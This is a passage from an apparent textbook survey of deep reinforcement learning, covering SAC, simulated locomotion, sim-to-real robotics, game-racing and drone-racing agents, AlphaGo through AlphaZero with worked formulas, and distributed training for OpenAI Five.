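The entropy H measures how random the policy's choice is, and the temperature α sets how strongly that randomness is rewarded. For a choice between two actions, the best policy makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future entropy bonuses. If the Q-values are 5 and 4, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time at α = 1 and almost always at α = 0.1. If they are equal, it picks each action half the time. The bonus keeps the agent trying actions that look nearly as good as the best, but the agent rarely tries clearly poor ones. SAC also uses twin critics.

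When Haarnoja and colleagues replaced SAC's random policy with a deterministic one, results on a simulated humanoid varied much more from run to run. SAC was sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. With small rewards the policy stayed nearly random, and with large ones it stopped exploring too soon.

In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, SAC roughly matched its competitors, including TD3, on the easier tasks and clearly beat them on the harder ones. The results in the table above favor TD3, even though Fujimoto and colleagues ran SAC with Haarnoja and colleagues' code. Random seeds and details of the code can change results this much, so neither comparison settles which algorithm is better.

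### Running and jumping in simulation

Designers of walking agents often wrote elaborate rewards for posture, foot placement and smoothness. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) tested whether training in varied environments could replace much of this reward design. They used a distributed version of PPO with a KL penalty to train three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that moved only in a vertical plane, a quadruped and a humanoid with 21 powered joint movements. The main reward was for forward speed. Each attempt used a newly generated course with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, walls or platforms, and the agent received measurements of the ground ahead.

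The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, and the quadruped learned to steer around walls, although the reward had no terms for jumping, crouching or turning. A walker improved faster on a course where the hurdles grew gradually than on one that mixed low and high hurdles from the start, since an agent that never clears a hurdle by chance has no success to learn from. Walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles also tended to cope better with changed friction, slopes and rubble than those trained on flat ground.

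The rewards were simple but gave some guidance. The walker lost reward if its torso leaned or dropped too far, and the humanoid earned a bonus at each step for staying up. Even so, the humanoid's results varied widely between runs with the same settings. In some runs it got stuck at a low score, and in others it learned effective but ungainly ways of running.

### From simulation to hardware

In one benchmark, the humanoid trained on batches of 128,000 time steps. At 50 steps per second, one real robot would need about 43 minutes to collect a single batch, and it would fall many times. Most robotics researchers therefore trained policies in simulation and then transferred them to real robots. However, an agent can come to depend on inaccuracies in the simulator.

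Domain randomisation varies the simulator's details during training so that the network can't rely on them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. With enough variation, the network may handle a real photograph like another simulated image. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. The experiment tested vision, but researchers can randomise masses, friction and delays in the same way. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, then randomise around the calibrated values. They often give the policy a memory so that it can infer from recent movements how the current body behaves.

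Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI extended this approach in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their system automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. A five-fingered robot hand then solved a real Rubik's cube using a policy trained only in simulation, and the policy's memory helped it adapt during the attempt. A conventional solver chose which faces to turn, while the learned policy controlled the fingers. The transfer worked but was unreliable, with the hand succeeding in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 turns and only 20% when it needed 26.

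Researchers working on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, instead improved the least accurate part of the simulator, its model of the motors. The motion of rigid legs follows well-known physics, but motors are harder to model. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes the procedure: model the body, train a second network on real data to predict the torque each motor command produces, train the policy in the combined simulator and load it onto the robot. The original work, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), produced policies for following speed and turning commands, running fast and getting up after a fall.

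*ANYmal Parkour* (2023) combined three learned modules that let the robot cross obstacles without human demonstrations or a map prepared in advance. In one run, the robot used its motors' full torque to climb onto a platform 0.9 m high.

### Racing against human champions

Racing allows a direct comparison with people. Sony AI's GT Sophy drove in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a PlayStation game with realistic car physics. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). The agent controlled its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second. It learned with a form of SAC whose critics predicted the distribution of returns, as Rainbow's network does. It gained reward for progress along the track and lost reward for leaving the course or causing collisions.

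In July 2021, GT Sophy beat the best human times on all three test tracks, but a team of four agents lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. The researchers enlarged the network and changed the rewards and the mix of training opponents, and in October the agents won the rematch by 104 to 52. The agents showed expert control and racing tactics, but they raced in the same game they had trained in, not in physical cars, and they received the exact positions of nearby cars rather than an image of the road.

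*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a University of Zurich drone whose policy had to transfer from simulation to real flight. One network found the gates in the camera image, and conventional software combined this with motion-sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and speed. A small policy network then chose the total thrust and rotation rates. The researchers trained this policy in simulation with PPO in about 50 minutes. They then recorded a few real flights, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and used these differences to correct the simulator before further training.

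Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise, on an indoor course with seven gates:

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about a fifth of the time, so the wins alone do not establish that Swift was better. Swift also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human run. It lost only two of its ten lost races because it was slower, and the other eight involved collisions with a gate or the other drone. Swift reacted in about 40 ms, compared with 220 ms for the pilots, although its camera delivered fewer images per second than theirs.

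The Zurich team controlled the course and the hardware. The organisers chose both for an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, where a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest. The drone used a single forward-facing camera, and its network sent commands to the motors without a conventional controller in between. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that a policy trained in simulation can match experts outside its designers' laboratory.

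### Learning on the machine itself: Physical Atari

Learning directly on a robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but the robot must survive constant trial and error. Physical Atari, the camera-and-joystick machine from the previous section, costs less than $1,000 and has two main parts. A small computer with a 5-inch screen runs the games at 60 frames per second and shows the reward as a visual code beside the picture. A robot with three motors moves the joystick and presses its button.

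Javed and colleagues had to solve several mechanical problems before they could study learning. Plastic gears wore out, a connecting part broke and jerky movements damaged the joystick. The team fitted metal parts, put every moving part on ball bearings and smoothed the motion. They also added a software reflex, outside the learned policy, that stops a motor and cuts its torque for a millisecond if it draws too much current.

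This game keeps running while the agent chooses its move, whereas an emulator waits. The joystick responds roughly 165 ms, or about ten frames, after a change on the screen, not counting any time the network needs to choose an action. Javed and colleagues gave the network a summary of its recent actions as well as the image. The agent sends each action before updating its weights, so that learning does not delay the move.

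The agent learned for five and a half hours on each of six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. It improved on all of them, with similar results across four or five runs per game. The experiments took about 145 hours in total without human intervention. By comparison, the 2015 DQN trained on 200 million frames, equivalent to more than 38 days of play at normal speed.

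Javed and colleagues then moved policies with six hours of experience to a second robot and joystick of the same design. The policies did worse in all six games, especially where timing mattered most. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. These policies had trained on one machine without domain randomisation, so the test does not show how well a policy trained on many varied simulated machines would have performed. In Pong and Kangaroo, the researchers let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its performance improved again.

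## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from 2016

Most of the agents described so far are model-free. But in a board game the rules are an exact model, so a program can look ahead as far as its computing time allows. DeepMind's Go programs combined this planning with deep reinforcement learning, and successive versions relied less and less on human knowledge of the game.

### Why Go resisted search

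In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but in 2015 the best Go programs still played at amateur level.

Chess programs used minimax search, which looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that guarantees the best score against the opponent's best replies. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot change the choice.

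Go is much harder to search this way. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with 250 and 150 in Go. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³ possible games of chess and 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰ of Go. No program can search either in full, but a chess program can stop early and judge fairly well who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and the safety of a group may depend on a fight many moves away, so nobody had found a good scoring formula.

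Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, did without an evaluation function. It builds a tree of moves from the current position by repeating four steps. It follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, plays the game out from there with quick, partly random moves (a rollout), and uses the result to update the average score of every move along the path. Later simulations then try the moves with good averages more often. Plaat recalls that this seemed strange to researchers trained on minimax, who had learned that a search must try every move because a harmless-looking one may lead to an attack. Sampling deliberately skips some moves, but it worked much better in Go.

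### AlphaGo's networks and its search

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to narrow the choice of moves and to score positions. Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best predictor from any other research group. A much simpler rollout policy was right 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

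A copy of the policy network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training used a plain policy gradient, with a return of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Drawing opponents from a pool kept the network from overfitting to its latest version. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

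The last component was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They therefore had the improved policy network generate 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

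During a real game, the policy network's probabilities guided the tree search towards plausible moves. At the end of each path, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts.

The network trained to imitate human moves guided AlphaGo's search better than the network trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because human choices cover several promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reinforcement learning therefore helped the first AlphaGo mainly through the value network, which was trained on games played by the self-play policy.

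AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

### Lee Sedol and Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Since the Fan Hui match, DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network in several rounds on games that AlphaGo played with search.

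The match is best known for the 37th move of the second game, when AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalled that Go players "thought that maybe the operator had made a mistake". Silver credited the move with winning the game and called it a clear case of computer creativity. It is hard to say how much one move contributed to a win, and Silver is not a neutral judge, but professionals now treat the move as a reasonable option.

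Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, move 78. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that AlphaGo had given that move a low probability and then failed to find the right continuation. The networks make the search manageable by ruling out most moves, but AlphaGo can play badly when they rule out an important one.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, showed that the human games were unnecessary. It described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. A single network takes in the stones on the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the game's result, and the program uses no rollouts.

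AlphaGo Zero trains in a loop. The network produces candidate moves, and a search of 1,600 simulations usually finds a better one. The program plays the move the search selects, and training adjusts the network to predict both that move and the eventual winner. The next search starts from better candidates, so it selects stronger moves, which become the new training targets.

Within a search, each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the move with the highest score:

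score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached so far through move *a*, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to *a*, N(a) is the number of visits to *a*, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *k* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits so far.

Suppose a position has had 16 visits and *k* is 1. Move A has a value of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 and 10 visits, so its score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/11 = 0.57. Move B has a value of 0.4, a probability of 0.6 and 6 visits, so its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/7 = 0.74. The search tries B, although A has the higher average value. If B's value stayed at 0.4, the search would choose B nine times in a row before its bonus shrank enough for A to score higher.

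At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into recommended move probabilities, written π. If move A received 1,120 of the 1,600 visits and move B the other 480, π would be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its move from these probabilities to keep the games varied. After that it always plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search may try any legal move.

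Training then reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and p(a) is the network's probability for move *a*. The last term discourages large weights. If the player to move went on to win and the network had estimated 0.6, the first term is 0.4² = 0.16. If the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the second term is 0.79, and it would fall to 0.61, its minimum, if the network matched the search exactly.

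The value target is the game's final result, not another estimate, so value learning involves no bootstrapping and avoids the deadly triad. This may be one reason why Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work on self-play had led them to expect.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the Seoul match, and won 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament with five seconds per move. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the time.

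| Program | Learned from human games | Hardware | Elo | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 against professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| The same network without search | no | not given | 3,055 | none |

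(A TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks.) The 100–0 result was due partly to AlphaGo Zero's more modern network, and not only to self-play. In a separate test, a deeper type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The match against AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, because Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm but began with human games and hand-made features. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It did so more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

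AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, and later dropped some of them for variations nobody had known. Top players now study these variations, which is broader evidence of new knowledge than Move 37. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

### AlphaZero and the Stockfish dispute

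AlphaGo Zero still used some facts specific to Go, such as the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed these and applied the resulting program, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero predicts the expected outcome instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can be drawn. It also updates one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it won more than 55% of its test games against the old one. The settings were the same for all three games except for the amount of exploration noise. AlphaZero still received the rules of each game, which its successor, MuZero, did not need.

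AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. Each run used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The finished program then played 100 games on a single machine with 4 TPUs.

| Game | Training | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
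| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It trained this quickly because it used 5,000 chips. The full nine-hour training run would have taken about five years on one chip.

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, although earlier chess programs based on that method had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues suggested that it worked in AlphaZero because it averages the neural network's evaluations over many positions, which lets errors cancel. Alpha-beta is a form of minimax, which passes the most extreme evaluations up the tree, so one bad misjudgment by the network can decide the move.

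Chess players objected to the match conditions. According to chess24's summary of the complaint, Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed, ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and had to spend exactly one minute on every move instead of managing its own time as it normally could.

DeepMind reran the match for the final paper. According to Google DeepMind (2018), each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the computer chess championship. Stockfish's memory for stored positions rose from 1 GB to 32 GB, and ChessBase notes that it was also given tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, although *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that the book helped Stockfish win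 a substantial number of games with White.

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in 2017 and 57% in 2018, so its lead fell from about 100 Elo points to about 50. The first match may therefore have exaggerated the gap, as critics said, but fairer conditions did not reverse the result. The two programs still ran on different kinds of chip, so no match between them could be exactly even.

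### Open versions and uses outside games

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code. Volunteers rebuilt it from the papers and pooled their computers to generate the training games. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, list Leela Zero, KataGo and ELF OpenGo for Go, Leela Chess Zero for chess and AobaZero for shogi. These programs let outsiders check the method and look for its weaknesses. Unlike AlphaZero, KataGo, which is among the strongest open Go programs, starts some of its training games from positions other than the empty board.

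DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to problems that it could restate as single-player games. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Its "board" is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so a shorter game gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. The best known method for two 4-by-4 matrices, which dated from 1969, needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

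AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correct output and for speed. Its routine for sorting three items used 17 instructions, one fewer than the existing routine, and engineers added its routines to a standard C++ library. A computer could check every result exactly, just as it can check who has won a game of Go. AlphaProof later used a related method for mathematical proofs.

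### Strong play and perfect play

Nobody can count AlphaZero's mistakes in chess or Go, because nobody knows the best move in every position. Some simpler games have exact solutions, and AlphaZero's method does surprisingly badly on them.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column shows who is winning. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. For example, heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 become 001, 010, 100, 100 and 011. Each column contains two 1s, so the player to move is losing.

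Neural networks have trouble learning parity, which is whether a count is odd or even, such as the number of 1s in a string of binary digits. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, and if one digit is hidden, the others give no clue to the answer. In Go, half the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead, so a network can start with rough patterns and refine them, but parity offers no such starting point. Self-play makes parity even harder to learn, because weak players often lose from winning positions and the network then trains on the wrong result. Zhou and Riis cite experiments in which a modest share of wrong labels left networks doing no better than guessing at parity.

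The researchers expected their AlphaZero-style agent to handle 50 or more heaps, but it could only handle fewer than ten. On larger boards, the value network did no better than guessing and the policy network gave the search no useful guidance, so the agent could not improve through self-play. Changing the training settings hardly helped.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked every move of agents similar to AlphaZero against exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, a player picks a square on a grid and removes it along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The researchers also trained a second agent whose network received hints from the solver about the best moves.

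| Game | Agent | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |
| Connect Four | with solver hints | 0 of 60 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with solver hints | 34 of 60 | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | with solver hints | 60 of 60 | 100% |

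The Connect Four solver gives faster wins higher scores, so some of the mismatches may be slower wins rather than errors. But in a sample game the position swung between won, drawn and lost, so the agent did give up winning positions. In Chomp, the agent made its first mistake on the first move.

On square Chomp boards, the self-play agent matched the solver on every winning turn of the sample games. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. No such simple rule is known for rectangles in general.

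Zhou and Riis attribute these failures mainly to the network, while Kong and colleagues suspect the training signal. The 10×11 results support the second explanation for boards of that size, since the network could evidently learn the right moves once a solver supplied them. But the agent with hints found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions on that board. It had learned the positions that came up in its usual games better than other Chomp positions. Opponents trained to exploit KataGo had already exposed a similar gap in Go.

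A standard AlphaZero agent starts every training game from the same position, so it gets little practice in situations that its own good play avoids. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart some games from positions the agent has misjudged. A position's regret is the average squared gap between the agent's evaluations from there onward and the final result. If the agent loses, which counts as −1, an evaluation of 0.8 contributes 1.8² = 3.24 and one of −0.9 contributes 0.01. An extra network learns to rank positions, including some that came up only in the search, by regret, and the agent replays those with the highest regret until its evaluations improve.

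On 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, regret-guided restarts gained an average of 77 Elo points over standard AlphaZero, enough to win about 61% of games against it. An earlier method that restarted from random past positions did slightly worse than standard AlphaZero on average, so the choice of positions matters. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a 9×9 Go agent that had almost stopped improving. Regret-guided restarts raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while neither of the other two methods improved it.

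## Large-scale training for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, from 2016

In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players make thousands of decisions in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The agents OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached expert level in these games without the look-ahead search that AlphaZero does during play. They learned by policy gradients from far more experience than one computer could produce, so researchers first had to spread training over many machines.

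### Many workers, one network

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) replaced DQN's replay memory with many copies of the game running at once. Its best method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), ran 16 workers on the CPU cores of one machine. Each worker plays its own copy for a few steps, calculates how the weights of a shared network should change, applies the change and carries on without waiting for the others. The workers are at different points in the game, so their updates don't all push the network the same way. A3C doesn't reuse old experience, so it can learn on-policy.

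A worker judges an action by its estimated advantage, which is a multi-step target over *k* steps minus the critic's estimate for the starting state:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

After four days of training on 16 CPU cores, A3C had a median human-normalised score of 117% over 57 Atari games with human starts. DQN scored 47.5% after eight days on a GPU, and DQN with prioritised replay scored 128%. A recurrent version of A3C had the highest mean, 623%, so the A3C paper's claim to have surpassed every earlier agent holds for the mean but not the median. A3C reached a given score 12.5 times as fast with 16 workers as with one. One-step Q-learning sped up 24 times, more than the number of workers, because it also needed less data when more workers collected it.

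### IMPALA and V-trace

Each A3C worker processes its own small batch of data, which makes poor use of a GPU. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separated playing from learning. Hundreds of actors only play and send their recorded experience to a central learner, which updates the network on large batches and periodically sends back the new weights. The system processed up to 250,000 frames per second, over 30 times as many as A3C on one machine.

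The drawback is a delay. By the time the learner uses a stretch of play, it may have updated the policy several times since the actor last copied it, so the data is slightly off-policy. A correction called V-trace compares the probability of each action under the learner's current policy π with its probability under the actor's older policy μ. The critic's target for the first state is

v₀ = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ · (c₀ · c₁ · … · cₜ₋₁) · ρₜ · δₜ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

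Both ρ and c are the ratio π(a|s) / μ(a|s), capped, usually at 1. Suppose V(s₀) is 5, the discount is 0.9 and the critic's errors δ over two steps are 2 and 4. The current policy is half as likely as the old one to take the first action and twice as likely to take the second, so the weights are 0.5 and, after capping, 1. The first weight also applies to the second error, because that error followed an action the current policy would take less often. The target is therefore 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 7.8, compared with 10.6 without the correction.

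Limiting *c* keeps the product of many ratios from becoming very noisy without changing what the critic eventually learns. Limiting ρ makes the critic learn the value of a policy somewhere between π and μ.

The correction matters more in some tasks than in others. In a laser-tag game, agents scored 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction. In a task where agents had to find a hidden platform, the scores were 46.8 and 40.3, and a simpler correction did better than V-trace.

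Espeholt and colleagues also used the extra speed to train one network on many tasks at once. On 30 tasks in a 3D world, it averaged 46.5% of human level, with each task capped at 100%, compared with 44.5% for 30 separately trained networks. On Atari, one network trained on all 57 games had a mean score of only 177%, compared with 958% for separate networks. The 3D tasks look alike and share the same controls, while most Atari games have little in common.

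Q-learning can use the same division of labour. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) introduced Ape-X, in which many actors fill a shared replay memory and a single learner draws from it. The actors set each experience's initial priority, so the learner can find surprising experiences without checking them all. R2D2 (2019) added a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over between steps and can therefore retain information that is no longer on screen. R2D2 replays short sequences of play, using the opening steps of each only to bring the internal state up to date.

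### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Each player controls one hero, who collects gold, buys items and grows stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per match.

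At each step the agent received some 16,000 numbers read directly from the game, such as the position and health of every visible unit. A human player could find out all of this, but only by moving the view around the map and clicking on things. The agent chose what to do, which unit to target, where to aim and exactly when to act, which gave a hero between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions on average. It reacted in 217 ms, slightly faster than the typical human time of 250 ms.

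The policy was a recurrent network with 159 million weights. Five copies with the same weights each controlled one hero, and one of the inputs identified that hero. OpenAI trained the network with PPO. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

A reward only for winning would give the agent one signal per 20,000 decisions. The designers therefore also rewarded about 20 things that Dota players agree are good, with weights chosen at the start of the project. A win was worth 5 points, destroying a barracks 6, and a hero's own death −1. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006, so a hero who earned 1,000 gold early on gained more than it would for winning. Three adjustments kept these rewards in proportion:

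- Each hero lost the average of what the enemy heroes earned, so a team could not profit from events that helped both sides equally.
- Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% per ten minutes of play, because heroes late in a match are so powerful that they collect rewards much faster.
- Heroes shared rewards according to a "team spirit" τ.

Hero *i*'s final reward was

rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄

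where ρᵢ is what the hero earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 point and the others nothing, then at τ = 0.3 that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. At τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. Training began at 0.3, so that each hero could learn to fight from a clear signal about its own actions, and ended at 1, because only the team's result matters. In a small experiment without the intermediate rewards, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but needed much more experience.

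The discount factor γ also changed during training. At γ = 0.9993, with 0.133 seconds between steps, rewards more than about three minutes away have little influence. Raising γ to extend this horizon to 6 to 12 minutes made an already skilled agent stronger.

OpenAI Five's training used up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network, about as many to choose moves, and up to 172,800 CPU cores to run the games. In tests early in training, data eight network versions out of date, a delay of only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so OpenAI Five used its data about once, the opposite of Ape-X's approach.

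### Ten months of network surgery

The project ran from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time Valve, the game's publisher, repeatedly changed the rules, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and inputs. Retraining from scratch after every change would have been too expensive, so the team modified the trained network instead, a process they called "surgery".

The simplest operation adds an input. Suppose part of the network computes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, and the researchers want to add x₃, the time until certain neutral units next appear. They give x₃ a weight of 0. The output doesn't change, so the agent plays exactly as before, and further training moves the weight away from 0 if the information helps. Doubling the size of the recurrent layer was harder, because new parts that all started at 0 would receive identical updates and stay identical. The team instead gave them random weights small enough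 not to harm play.

OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. In Dota 2, players can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, and a script originally decided when to do this. When OpenAI gave the decision to the network in every game at once, the network made poor choices, and then adapted its whole strategy to games with many poor revival decisions. The team learned to introduce such changes in a small share of games and slowly raise that share to 100%.

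Over 20 surgeries kept the agent up to date, including one for a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its most important match. But they also limited how good it became. After the project ended, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Within two months, and with about a fifth of the computation, Rerun was beating OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The old network had stopped improving at a lower level.

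By April 2019, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equivalent to a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for 770 days. This figure includes only network updates, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost.

### OG and the public matches

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. But the match left out much of the normal game. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts bought the agent's items, chose which abilities to upgrade and controlled the courier that delivers equipment.

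The choice of heroes also helped OpenAI Five. It could estimate its chance of winning from the two line-ups alone, and with 17 heroes there are only 4.9 million possible pairs of teams. A program calculated the estimates for all of these pairs in advance and picked heroes by minimax search. In the opening game, OG's first pick raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

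Two games are too few to reveal an agent's weaknesses, so OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, some of them straight after choosing heroes. Excluding abandoned games, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once. Some opponents may have found a repeatable weakness, although a few very strong teams could produce the same result.

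### AlphaStar: learning from replays

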